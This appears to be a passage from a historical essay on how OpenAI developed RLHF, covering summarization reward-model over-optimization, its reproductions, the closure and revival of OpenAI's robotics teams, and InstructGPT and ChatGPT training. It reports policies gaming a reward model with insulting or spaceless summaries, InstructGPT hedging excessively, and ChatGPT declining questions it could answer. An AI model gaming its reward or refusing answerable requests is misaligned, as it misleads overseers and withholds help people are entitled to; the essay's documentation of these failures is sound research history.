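To test how well a reward model held up under optimization, the team trained a series of policies against an earlier version of it, varying β, the strength of the KL penalty. At the usual β of 0.05, an extra 0.1 of predicted score makes a summary about 7 times as likely under the optimal policy. At a β of 0.01, the factor is about 22,000, so training will push the policy to exploit even small errors in the reward model. Labelers then compared summaries from each policy with the human-written ones.

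Light optimization improved the summaries. Under heavier optimization, the reward model kept predicting that people would like the summaries more, but the labelers liked them less. The labelers liked the summaries best when the predicted reward was about the same as that of the top 1 percent of human-written summaries.

OpenAI published an example of a summary written by an over-optimized policy. The original post was from a 28-year-old man asking whether he was too old to take up gymnastics. The summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and went on to insults. It still roughly conveyed what the post was about, which may be why the reward model scored it highly.

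The labelers judged these summaries correctly, unlike the copied summaries of 2019 and the simulated hand of 2017. The reward model scored them wrongly because they were far outside the narrow range of texts it had learned from. More comparisons of the strange summaries would have helped, as more comparisons of the endless rallies would have in Pong.

Optimizing against ROUGE failed in the same way, but quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than with the learned reward model. ROUGE also became worse at ranking summaries as the models improved. It agreed with labelers about 57 percent of the time on pairs from the supervised models, but only about 50 percent, the same as chance, on pairs from the models trained on human feedback. The reward model was therefore still the better target, even though it also failed under extreme optimization.

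### What the training cost

Fine-tuning the 6.7-billion-parameter model with PPO took about 320 GPU-days. Converting between this figure and OpenAI Five's 770 petaflop/s-days, which count arithmetic operations, would require knowing the type of GPU and how fully the program used it. The labels were also expensive, requiring thousands of hours of paid work plus the researchers' own time.

The safety team also tested how more data and larger models affected the reward model's accuracy on its own summarization task. It trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised prediction accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8.

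### Reproductions

OpenAI released the comparisons and a trained 1.3-billion-parameter model. In March 2024, a group led by Hugging Face published the first open reproduction of how the results improve with model size. The group used Pythia, a family of open language models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, with four training runs at each size. The group's two larger models beat the one OpenAI had released, and its best 6.9-billion-parameter model won nearly 80 percent of comparisons with the human-written summaries.

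GPT-3.5 judged these comparisons instead of people, so the percentages aren't directly comparable to OpenAI's. GPT-3.5 also chose longer summaries more often, and the group could not tell whether it was biased toward length or the longer summaries were better. But the PPO models beat the supervised ones at every length, which supports OpenAI's claim that length explains only part of the gain.

Two of the runs with the smallest model went wrong in the way OpenAI had described. Their KL divergence from the supervised model rose to about 50 and 85. With β at 0.05, this reduced their reward by 2.5 and 4.25 points, but the policy could gain more than that from the reward model by omitting the spaces between words. These runs had higher total reward, which PPO maximizes, than the others, yet GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20 percent of the time. Reward models of this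 size predicted people's choices correctly only about 63 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the largest.

The group also had to reconstruct details that the 2020 paper leaves out, as others had done for PPO2. The paper's formula for the reward model's starting weights omits a square root that is in the code. PPO ran for a million episodes on fewer than 117,000 posts, so it presumably went through them eight or nine times. The published settings, which closely follow OpenAI's, still include PPO2's value clipping.

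Each validation comparison has a confidence rating from 1 to 9. The group was puzzled that the reward models did best on pairs rated 1 as well as pairs rated 9, since a 1 seemed to mean the least confidence. The ratings probably run from a strong preference for one summary to a strong preference for the other. Accuracy is lowest near the middle of the scale, and no pair in the group's results has a rating of 5.

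The task has remained a standard test. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia on it with four passes over each batch, a clip range of 0.2 and a β of 0.05, the same values as in the 2024 reproduction. In *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025), plain PPO beat the supervised model in 64 to 70 percent of comparisons, depending on the model and which of two automatic judges was used. ReMax, a rival training method, scored between 63 and 71 percent, so PPO had no clear lead on this task by then.

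## The closure of the robotics team, 2020–2021

A month after the summarization paper appeared, OpenAI decided to stop its robotics research. The decision did not become public until July 2021, when the company explained it partly by saying that reinforcement learning with human feedback brought faster progress than robotics research.

### October 2020, not July 2021

Wojciech Zaremba, who had led the robotics team, revealed its closure in *What could make AI conscious?*, a Weights & Biases podcast interview. When the host, Lukas Biewald, asked why he had chosen to work on robotics, Zaremba answered that he had recently disbanded the team. VentureBeat reported the remark on 16 July 2021, along with a statement from an OpenAI spokesperson that the company had decided "last October" (October 2020) not to pursue further robotics research.

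Some later accounts date the closure to 2021 because the news came out that year. Wodecki (2024), in *OpenAI Revives Robotics Projects Following 2021 Shutdown*, gives 2021 in the headline and 2020 in the text.

When OpenAI closed the robotics team in October 2020, the Rubik's Cube results were a year old. OpenAI had been offering access to GPT-3 for about four months through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software use the model. It had not yet released InstructGPT or Codex, its code-writing model. OpenAI's commercial success in 2021 came too late to have caused the closure, although the prospect of it could have played a part.

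### Zaremba's reasons

Zaremba began with data. OpenAI made great progress wherever it had plenty of data, he said, and robotics did not have it.

His second reason was the company's purpose. The decision had been hard for him, and he still believed strongly in the team's approach. He thought a robotics company would have carried on, but OpenAI wanted to build artificial general intelligence, and for that goal "some components" were missing.

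He then compared the team's original bet, on self-generated data and reinforcement learning, with pre-training. He now thought pre-training gave a model "100X cheaper IQ points", and that other techniques might follow it. In his example, GPT-3, pre-training meant training a model to predict the next word in a large amount of text. To do this well, the model has to build internal representations that also let it solve many tasks it was not specifically trained on.

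The figure of 100 is figurative, since Zaremba gave no measurements. The comparison is still reasonable, because a pretrained language model can start on a new task with a few examples, while OpenAI had to train its robot hand further to switch from handling a block to handling a prism.

Later in the interview Zaremba said robotics needed either a natural way to collect a lot of robot data or a video model as powerful as the text models of the day. He thought such a model would be much easier to train to handle objects. But video needs far more computing than text. He said a word carries a lot of information in a few bits, whereas a video model has to process several images at a time, each a few hundred pixels wide and high. A single uncompressed color image of 300 by 300 pixels takes about 2.2 million bits, compared with about 16 for one of GPT-2's tokens. Models compress images before working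 on them, so the real gap is smaller, but Zaremba still put it at orders of magnitude.

Such a model would also probably be too large to run in real time. Dactyl had to choose its movements about 12 times a second. Zaremba concluded that robotics had several unsolved problems at once, and he preferred fields with only one or two. He said OpenAI had started all sorts of projects in its early days without knowing exactly what it wanted to build, and had narrowed its focus as that became clearer.

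Biewald also asked what he would do if he were running a robotics company. Zaremba's answer had little to do with the way OpenAI had trained the hand:

1. Find a task with a large enough market and movements that don't look too complicated. He considered picking objects up and placing them elsewhere completely tractable.
2. Hire many people to operate the robots and record a million of their movements. (The transcript has "parallel operation", probably a mishearing of "teleoperation", or remote control.)
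3. Train a model to imitate the recordings.

He was repeatedly surprised by how much supervised learning could do, and he thought people avoided it because they were so excited about reinforcement learning. This was a big change from his team's work on the hand, which had used no demonstrations.

In a Lex Fridman Podcast interview released on 29 August 2021, Wojciech Zaremba added a further step. After training robots on recordings, a company would deploy them, have people correct their mistakes, and use the corrections as new training data. He approved of Tesla's work on self-driving cars for this reason.

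Zaremba also told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he expected AI to advance first in the digital world, because digital work leaves plenty of recorded data and software can reach billions of people quickly, while robots have to be manufactured and shipped. Robotic arms and hands cost tens of thousands of dollars, perhaps \$100,000, and he thought the price would have to fall to about \$1,000 before households bought them. This was the closest he came to a commercial argument, but he was talking about robots in general, not the closure.

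His account is the best evidence available because he made the decision. But he gave it at least several months later, when he was already running other teams and had good reason to find their approach convincing. His account does fit OpenAI's view in 2018 that simulation was its main route to more capable AI. If pre-training had come to look like a better route, a company that cared mainly about general intelligence had little reason to keep a robotics team.

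### The claim about human feedback

An OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat that the company had advanced reinforcement learning through the Rubik's Cube and other projects, and had then decided to "refocus the team on other projects". The spokesperson said that, because AI was improving rapidly, human feedback and other methods had brought "faster progress" in the company's reinforcement learning research.

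So OpenAI regarded the robotic hand and human feedback as two approaches to reinforcement learning research, and thought human feedback was moving faster. Its statement suggests, if anything, that the two projects were competing for the same people and money. OpenAI did not say that human feedback had grown out of the work on the hand, or that the robotics team went to work on human feedback.

In October 2020, OpenAI's main evidence for training language models on human feedback, besides the GPT-2 experiments, was the summarization paper, in which a model trained this way beat a supervised model ten times its size. Training the larger summarization model with PPO had taken about 320 GPU-days. The Rubik's Cube policy had used 64 optimizer GPUs for several months. Assuming three months, that is 5,760 GPU-days, or 18 times as many, not counting the machines that ran the simulations. The robot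 hand still seldom solved a fully scrambled cube.

This comparison is rough because the GPUs may have differed, and it favors the language model because it leaves out the cost of pre-training and thousands of hours of paid labeling. But OpenAI was paying for pre-training anyway, and once a good language model existed, improving it with human feedback was cheap. No such model existed for a robot hand. The spokesperson's reason and Zaremba's are therefore compatible. Human feedback is an example of the "other techniques" that Zaremba thought might follow pre-training.

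Zaremba did not mention human feedback when he explained the closure, but elsewhere in the interview he gave it as an example of safety work. He said researchers had wanted to tell a model what is good and what is bad, and had begun with the simplified academic question of whether a summary was good. The work had turned out to improve what the models could do, he said, although "motivation was from safety perspective". His account supports the evidence from the earlier papers that human feedback at OpenAI began with the safety researchers. It is useful testimony because he headed the robotics team and could have claimed some of the credit.

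### GPT-3, the API and money

Journalists suggested a further explanation. VentureBeat thought that the closure might reflect OpenAI's economic situation, and Analytics India Magazine's *Why Did OpenAI Disband Its Robotics Team?* took the same view a month later. The explanations on offer rest on different kinds of evidence:

| Explanation | Who gave it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics lacked data | Zaremba | Testimony of the person who decided |
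| Pre-training was a cheaper route to general intelligence | Zaremba | Testimony of the person who decided |
| Human feedback brought faster progress | OpenAI's spokesperson | Company statement, nine months later |
| Robotics was too expensive | VentureBeat, Analytics India Magazine | Inference from other companies' troubles |
| OpenAI needed products after its deal with Microsoft | VentureBeat | Inference from the order of events |

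The argument that expense led to the closure draws on the experience of other companies. Rethink Robotics, which made industrial robots, had closed after failing to find a buyer. Boston Dynamics had passed from Google to SoftBank to Hyundai, and Honda had retired its humanoid robot Asimo. VentureBeat also said that DeepMind was moving from prestige projects towards commercial ones as its costs rose. However, the robot makers were selling robots or hoping to, while OpenAI had one research project with a few robot hands, and most of the project's expense was computing.

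The Microsoft deal's role in the closure is harder to assess. Microsoft agreed to invest \$1 billion in OpenAI and gained the right to license some of its technology. VentureBeat placed the announcement about a year before its article, but Microsoft made it in July 2019, three months before OpenAI showed the hand solving the cube. The robotics team then continued for another fifteen months, so the deal did not lead straight to the closure. The two companies announced Microsoft's exclusive license to GPT-3 in September 2020, much closer to the closure. That license showed that a language model could be worth a lot of money to OpenAI's main investor, and nobody had made a similar offer for the hand.

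Bob McGrew, who had helped lead the robotics project, gives some support to the commercial explanation. In Sequoia Capital's 2025 interview *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he said that OpenAI had pursued robotics as "a demonstration of the power of machine learning", not for commercial motives. In 2016, he had taught a robot to play checkers and concluded that robotics was great fun but very far from commercialization. Such a project is easy to defend while a company needs demonstrations, and harder once it has a product. But McGrew did not say that this was why OpenAI closed the team.

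McGrew recalled that when OpenAI had trained GPT-3 in 2020 but not yet released it, the people in the room knew that "something epochal has happened", and the plan that followed was fairly obvious to them. They would scale up pre-training to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and add other kinds of input until a model could use a computer. They were also starting to experiment with giving models more computing time to work on an answer. He did not include robots in this plan. He was speaking five years later, after the plan had worked, and may have remembered it as more obvious than it was.

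The evidence that GPT-3 changed OpenAI's priorities is stronger than the evidence for a financial motive, because it comes from two people who had run the robotics work and it fits the timing of the closure. No witness has given the financial explanation, but it could still be true. Zaremba told Biewald that some aspects of safety had become commercially important and that selling GPT-3 was good practice for releasing more powerful systems. By 2020 OpenAI hardly had to choose between its research plan and its business, because language models served both.

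The API's popularity cannot by itself explain the closure of the robotics team. VentureBeat reported that more than 300 applications were using GPT-3 and that it was producing 4.5 billion words a day, but those figures date from 2021.

### Codex and the team's leaders

OpenAI moved the team to other work instead of dismissing it, according to its statement. The subsequent jobs of three leaders are on record:

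| Person | Part in the robotic hand | Later work at OpenAI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wojciech Zaremba | Led the robotics team | Head of the language and code generation teams by August 2021 | Lex Fridman Podcast |
| Peter Welinder | Worked on the vision network, led parts of the project | Vice president of product and partnerships, responsible for selling GPT-3 and Codex | Weights & Biases' *Peter & Boris — Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3* |
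| Bob McGrew | Led parts of the project, helped set its research directions | Helped shape the research plan from GPT-3 onwards, later head of research | Sequoia Capital |

All three moved to language models, and none of these accounts mentions them working on human feedback. Three managers can't represent a whole team, and managers with good records often get new teams whatever the subject. Welinder made the most surprising move, from working on a robot's cameras to the commercial side of the company.

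After robotics, Zaremba's main project was Codex, which VentureBeat describes as a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on billions of lines of public code. It powered GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests whole lines of code to programmers as they type. Code had what Zaremba had found missing in robotics. Programmers had already put an enormous amount of it online, and OpenAI could deliver the result over the internet. Zaremba told Fridman that programmers' reactions to Copilot varied, that some were afraid of it, and that many came to love it once they tried it.

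OpenAI did not need PPO, simulation or human comparisons to make Codex. For Zaremba, at least, leaving robotics meant leaving reinforcement learning for a time. He had already told Biewald that he was managing other teams and that they had made significant progress he couldn't yet discuss, probably meaning Codex.

It is unclear whether the team carried anything besides its experience from the robot hand to language models. Zaremba said that robotics had given OpenAI "plenty of insights for other projects", and McGrew said that some of the team's ideas had later played into large language models, but neither gave an example. Both had led the project and were unlikely to say that it had taught them nothing, so their remarks are weak evidence for any particular transfer.

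### A second robotics team, 2024–2026

OpenAI returned to robotics less than four years after the decision, this time starting with language models. Wodecki reported in June 2024 that the company was advertising for engineers to train multimodal language models, which handle images as well as text, for its partners' robots. A successful applicant would be "one of the first members of the team". OpenAI's startup fund had already invested in two makers of humanoid robots, Figure AI in California and 1X in Norway. 1X used a modified version of ChatGPT to let its Eve robots process and respond to commands.

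Unlike the first team, the new one had a pretrained model to build on. McGrew made the same point in 2025, saying that his team had spent years on one problem, while a company like Physical Intelligence could take on laundry, cardboard boxes and egg crates within months. People could now describe a task to a robot in words, and the robot could start out already able to interpret images well.

The plan to work through partners did not last. Figure ended its partnership with OpenAI in February 2025 and said it would develop its own AI (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*). OpenAI opened its own robotics laboratory in San Francisco the same month, according to unnamed sources cited in TMTPost's *OpenAI Builds Humanoid Robotics Lab, Expands More Than Fourfold Since Launch* (2026). This probably explains why sources disagree about when the team returned. Shao gives 2024, while The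 Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots* gives January 2025.

By January 2026 the laboratory had about 100 people collecting data and was teaching a robotic arm basic household tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI is quietly rebuilding its robotics team* described job postings that mentioned training by both remote control and simulation. OpenAI had also hired Chengshu Li, a Stanford researcher who had worked on tests for household humanoids. In 2021 Zaremba had recommended this approach of paying many people to produce examples for a robot, though there is no evidence that the laboratory got the idea from him. TMTPost's sources called the effort exploratory and not central to OpenAI's mission.

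The second robotics effort grew more ambitious during the year. *Sam Altman Revives OpenAI's Robotics Ambitions in Hiring Push* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Altman advertised jobs in hardware, systems, operations and machine learning at the end of May. He said the team had grown out of a research program on simulating the world, led by Aditya Ramesh. That program had also taken in the team behind Sora, OpenAI's video generator, after the company shut down the Sora app. So the second effort had turned to video models, one of the two ways back to robotics that Zaremba had named.

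The stated aim was to build robots that would help skilled workers construct infrastructure and, in the long run, to build a personal robot for everyone. Engadget's *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot* reports that Altman answered "We will" when asked whether OpenAI would build a humanoid. He hoped for a "cool demo" in 2027 and thought robots would not be walking the streets for a few years after that. He considered the robot's body less important than its "brain", but OpenAI was also recruiting people to design custom actuators, the motors and gears that move a robot's joints.

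The team may also have lost a senior member, Caitlin Kalinowski, a hardware executive whom OpenAI hired from Meta in 2024. Humanoid.guide's *OpenAI robotics hiring expands, raising stakes for humanoids* repeats a report that she resigned in March 2026 over the company's work for the Pentagon.

### The second closure, November 2026

On 13 November 2026 Shao reported in Fortune that OpenAI had disbanded its robotics team again. The researchers joined the main research team under Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and the applied robotics and hardware teams joined the product organization under Greg Brockman. The decision must have been recent, because OpenAI had booked a stand at CoRL, a robotics conference in Austin that week, which Shao found empty.

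OpenAI denied that it was retreating from robotics. Its spokesperson said researchers had assumed at the start of the year that the best approach was to build on models such as Sora, which must represent some of how the physical world works to make realistic videos. Since then, general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, had proved able to control robots directly, so the company moved its robotics researchers to the teams that build those models. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, took this as a sign that OpenAI regarded robotics as "no longer a special problem".

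OpenAI gave up on robots in 2020 because they could not benefit from pre-training, but it closed a separate robotics team six years later because it had come to believe that they could. Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026) offers some evidence for the new belief. It cites an Nvidia study in which an agent based on Astra succeeded at 74.8 percent of object-handling tasks, compared with 51 percent for the best specialized robotics model in the ranking. But the study used a simulation, and OpenAI's work with a robotic hand had shown how much performance can drop between a simulation and a real robot.

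Shi also warned that large language models are slow and run on distant servers, so a robot that depends on one needs a constant connection. Zaremba had worried about the same thing in 2021. Shi still saw a place for small models on the robot's own computer. Russ Tedrake, an MIT professor who runs the startup Walden Robotics, argued that robotics companies have an advantage over AI laboratories because their robots already work in places such as factories and bring back data.

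As in 2020, the press looked for a financial motive. Shao noted that Altman had told staff to abandon "side quests", that OpenAI had reportedly made an operating loss of \$10.9 billion in the latest quarter, and that it was preparing for a possible stock market listing. The pressure on costs is well documented this time, so money is a more plausible part of the explanation than it was in 2020, though OpenAI again gave only technical reasons. In response to the news, OpenAI engineer David Schnurr said that robotics work was continuing and that 15 positions were open. 钟 (2026), in *OpenAI组织调整，解散机器人团队*, noted that the company was advertising more than 800 jobs in all.

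## InstructGPT and ChatGPT, 2021–2022

In January 2021, three months after deciding to close its robotics team, OpenAI put its first instruction-following models on the API. It developed them into InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human demonstrations and rankings. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) presented InstructGPT as the first use of the company's alignment research in a product, though most of the people who had started that research no longer worked there. In late 2022, OpenAI made ChatGPT with the same method it had used for InstructGPT.

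### The change of people

All three OpenAI researchers who worked on the 2017 paper about learning from human preferences left the company around the start of 2021. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown founded Anthropic, a competing AI company, with several colleagues. Paul Christiano returned to theoretical research and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

Christiano described the handover in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He had taken over the larger language team from Geoffrey Irving, who started it in 2018 and later went to DeepMind. After the summarization paper, the method seemed ready for production, so some of the team began applying it to OpenAI's products. Ryan Lowe came to lead that effort, which became a separate team. Jan Leike, who had worked on the 2017 paper at DeepMind before moving to OpenAI, took over the rest of the original team.

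Leike and Lowe led the Alignment team's joint project on InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* has 20 authors, and nine of them link it to earlier work:

| Earlier work | Authors of the InstructGPT paper |
|---|---|
| Human feedback, 2017–2020 | Christiano, Leike, Lowe, Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu |
| PPO and Baselines | John Schulman |
| Other reinforcement learning | Jacob Hilton |
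| Robotic hand | Alex Ray, Peter Welinder |

The paper marks nine people as primary authors, including all five in the first row of the table and none of the other four. The two people from robotics are weak evidence that InstructGPT drew on the robotic hand project, because Ray had already helped with OpenAI's announcement of the 2017 preference work, and Welinder's later job was selling GPT-3, the product that InstructGPT improved.

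### Schulman's route to language models

Schulman is the strongest personal link between PPO and ChatGPT. Manke, who interviewed him for the University of California, writes that Schulman co-founded OpenAI in December 2015, shortly before finishing his PhD at Berkeley, and later led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT. Patel interviewed him in 2024 and introduced him as both the leader of ChatGPT's creation and the author of PPO. By then Schulman ran post-training, the stage where a company adapts a pretrained model to its users.

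In the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano gave a different reason for Schulman's move than for his own. He wrote that Schulman was interested in reinforcement learning and turned to language models after GPT-3 had succeeded where other kinds of model had not. Christiano thought Schulman would have done so even if nobody had developed RLHF. This is a colleague's view of Schulman's motives, but it fits the author lists, and it attributes the move to GPT-3 rather than Dota 2.

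WebGPT (2021), an early joint project, taught GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web in a text-only browser. Schulman and Hilton worked on it with Ouyang and Wu from the summarization team. People demonstrated how to find answers, others compared the model's answers, and a reward model learned from the comparisons. The best version wrote many answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest, without needing PPO. TwinMind's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, a machine-made summary of Schulman's interview with Patel, groups WebGPT with OpenAI's first exploration of chat.

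### Demonstrations, rankings and PPO

GPT-3 had learned to continue text rather than to follow instructions. When researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, it produced three more requests for stories. This was a reasonable continuation, since web pages often contain lists of writing exercises. Customers got around the problem by putting examples in their prompts.

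The Alignment team followed the 2019 and 2020 work on GPT-2 and summaries, but extended it from one task to anything customers asked for. It hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a test of how they handled sensitive material. The training had three stages:

1. Contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This set had about 13,000 training prompts.
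2. Contractors ranked several of the models' responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. This set had about 33,000 prompts.
3. The supervised model trained with PPO against the reward model on about 31,000 prompts, all from customers. This stage needed no new human labels.

Most prompts came from the Playground, a web page where customers could try OpenAI's models. OpenAI told them that it might train on what they typed. The team took at most 200 prompts from any one user and kept prompts from customers in the test set out of the training data. People rarely typed instructions into the original GPT-3, so the contractors wrote the first prompts themselves, partly from the uses that companies had listed when they applied for the API. OpenAI trained an early model on demonstrations for these prompts and released it, and customers then supplied the instructions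 for the next round.

Forty-six percent of the prompts for the reward model were requests to write something, and only 4 percent were requests for summaries. More than 96 percent of the data was in English.

Having contractors rank responses produced more comparisons for the same amount of reading. Ranking four responses gives six pairs, and ranking nine gives 36. With four to nine responses per prompt, 33,000 prompts give at least about 200,000 pairs, roughly three times as many as in the summarization dataset. However, each response appears in several pairs, and when the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together prevented this, and the network then had to process each response only once.

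InstructGPT still used the Bradley–Terry formula, as in 2017, to turn scores into predicted choices. Contractors agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, about as often as OpenAI's researchers had agreed on summaries.

The team used one 6-billion-parameter reward model to train policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. As in 2020, the value network was separate from the policy and began as a copy of the reward model. The team had found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, which would have made it a poor starting point for the value network.

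### PPO-ptx

Reinforcement learning made the model better at what customers wanted but lowered its scores on several public tests, including SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (common sense), and French-to-English translation. The team called this an "alignment tax" and worried that developers would prefer an unaligned model if the aligned one performed worse.

The remedy was to keep some pre-training going during PPO. The team called this version PPO-ptx, and it maximizes

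$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{web text}}\left[\log \pi(x)\right]$$

- The first part is the reward from 2019: the reward model's score r for response y to prompt x, minus the KL penalty.
- π is the policy, and ρ is the supervised model it started from.
- The second part is the ordinary goal of pre-training, a high probability for text from GPT-3's original training data.
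- γ sets the weight of that second part. (It has nothing to do with the discount factor that usually goes by the same letter.) Plain PPO is the case γ = 0.

With this change, the model's scores on the public tests fell much less, and it passed GPT-3 on HellaSwag, while the contractors liked its answers about as much as before. It still lagged behind GPT-3 on SQuAD, DROP and translation.

The team also tried a heavier KL penalty as an alternative, but it reduced the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on SQuAD and DROP. A likely reason is that the penalty compares the two models only on responses to customers' prompts, so it does little to preserve skills those prompts seldom require. A sample of web text covers a much wider range of skills.

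The whole procedure took little computing compared with pre-training. GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days to pre-train. Supervised fine-tuning of the 175-billion-parameter model took 4.9 more, and PPO-ptx took 60. OpenAI Five had used about 770 on its optimizer GPUs alone, nearly 13 times as much as PPO-ptx.

### What InstructGPT did better and worse

The result that drew most attention came from the smallest model. Contractors preferred the responses of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. They judged the 175-billion-parameter version against several models of its own size:

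| Compared with | Share of comparisons that InstructGPT won |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% (±3) |
| GPT-3 with examples in the prompt | 71% (±4) |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations | 73% (±2) |
| GPT-3 after fine-tuning on FLAN, a collection of public language tasks | 78% (±4) |
| GPT-3 after fine-tuning on T0, a similar collection | 79% (±4) |

The prompt in the second row came from a competition between Lowe and his colleague Diogo Almeida, who each spent an hour looking for the text that would best make GPT-3 follow instructions. They used the reward model to pick the winner, which was one of Almeida's.

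The contractors who had supplied the training data also judged the models, a kind of evaluation that Ziegler and colleagues had called perilous in 2019. The team therefore also tested the models on a second group, which had produced no training data and taken no screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. The test prompts might also have skewed the comparison, because customers had written them for early InstructGPT models. The team repeated the comparison on prompts written for GPT-3, and the results hardly changed.

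Other gains were smaller or depended on the test:

- Invented facts: on tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made something up 21 percent of the time and GPT-3 41 percent.
- Truthfulness: on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers, the paper's introduction reports truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3's. Its results section calls the improvement small but significant, and the smallest PPO-ptx model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.
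- Toxicity: InstructGPT wrote about 25 percent fewer toxic responses than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect, and no fewer without that request. When told to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3.
- Bias: there was no significant improvement on two standard tests.

The toxicity results follow from the model having learned to do what the user says. During training, the contractors put helpfulness first, even for harmful requests. They put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. Researchers at Anthropic ran into the same conflict. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that a reward model trained mainly to judge either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance at judging the other, but that one trained on both kinds of data could judge both.

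InstructGPT also repeated the old pattern in which a policy exaggerates what its judges reward. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict this because too many factors were involved. The team suspected that its instructions were the cause. They told contractors to reward modesty about what one knows, so the reward model learned to score hedged answers higher, and PPO then trained the policy to hedge. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT listed several theories, which the team blamed on a lack of training prompts with false premises.

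InstructGPT also showed evidence of generalization. It could answer questions about code and often follow instructions in other languages, though both were rare in its fine-tuning data. For the frog prompt, it wrote a story in French. The team chose these prompts to illustrate the behavior and did not measure how often it occurred.

The researchers specified whose preferences the model had learned: those of the contractors, who were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia; their own, since they wrote the labeling instructions; and those of the API's customers, who had come off a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees.

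### The models that customers used

OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API on 27 January 2022. It named RLHF and PPO as the method in its announcement, but added in a footnote that the deployed models were updated versions, trained on the same human data with a "similar but slightly different training method". Many readers missed the difference and assumed they were using the PPO models from the research.

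OpenAI later published an index of its models for researchers. According to the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, the index listed text-davinci-002 under a method called FeedME, in which a model learns to imitate human-written demonstrations and those of its own outputs that contractors rated 7 out of 7. The index listed text-davinci-001, presumably the January default, under the same method.

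| Date | Model | Training after pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | First instruction-following models | Imitation of demonstrations |
| January 2022 | InstructGPT as API default | Probably FeedME |
| 2022 | text-davinci-002 | FeedME, on a newer base model |
| 28 November 2022 | text-davinci-003 | PPO against a reward model |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | Imitation of conversations, then PPO |

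Going by OpenAI's descriptions, API customers first got a large model trained with PPO in November 2022, nearly two years after the first instruction-following models. Some people call FeedME RLHF because it uses human feedback, but it has neither a reward model nor a policy gradient. PPO therefore contributed little directly to the early commercial success of instruction-following models on the API. The Decoder reported that OpenAI would retire the three text-davinci models on 4 January 2024.

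### ChatGPT

When OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT, it said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in data collection. ChatGPT started from a GPT-3.5 series model that finished training in early 2022. For the supervised stage, trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogues. To collect comparisons, it took messages the chatbot had written in conversations with trainers, generated several alternatives to each, and had trainers rank them. It then trained the model with PPO against the resulting reward models and repeated the process several times.

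OpenAI showed the effect with a question about Christopher Columbus's visit to the US in 2015. InstructGPT replied that he had been very excited to be there. ChatGPT first pointed out that he had died in 1506, then played along. OpenAI chose this single example, but the Alignment team had recorded that InstructGPT sometimes accepted false premises.

Several of the faults that OpenAI listed for ChatGPT came from its training method. Reinforcement learning had "no source of truth", because the reward model could only estimate what trainers would like. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions that it could answer. The model also wrote too much, which OpenAI attributed to trainers preferring longer answers that looked more thorough and to over-optimization, citing the summarization paper. Labelers had also preferred long summaries in 2020, and OpenAI had still not removed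 the bias two years later.

The acknowledgements name 87 people. Schulman comes first and Hilton fourth, and ten of InstructGPT's 20 authors are on the list. So are many people from the work on games and robots:

- Dota 2: Greg Brockman, Christopher Hesse, Jakub Pachocki, Szymon Sidor
- Robotic hand: Matthias Plappert, Jerry Tworek, Lilian Weng, Wojciech Zaremba
- Hide-and-seek: Ingmar Kanitscheider

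The people who built Rapid contributed to ChatGPT, which gives some support to the popular account of a path from Dota to ChatGPT. But the list does not give anyone's role. It isn't alphabetical, and all of these people except Zaremba, who is thirtieth, appear in its second half. They may have worked on the GPT-3.5 base model or on computing infrastructure. OpenAI did not credit any Dota or robotics software.

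### Whether PPO was necessary

In OpenAI's own comparison, InstructGPT beat the supervised model of the same size 73 percent of the time. But the reinforcement learning stage added both PPO and rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts, while the supervised model was trained only on demonstrations for 13,000 prompts. The comparison therefore does not show whether PPO worked better than another way of using the rankings would have.

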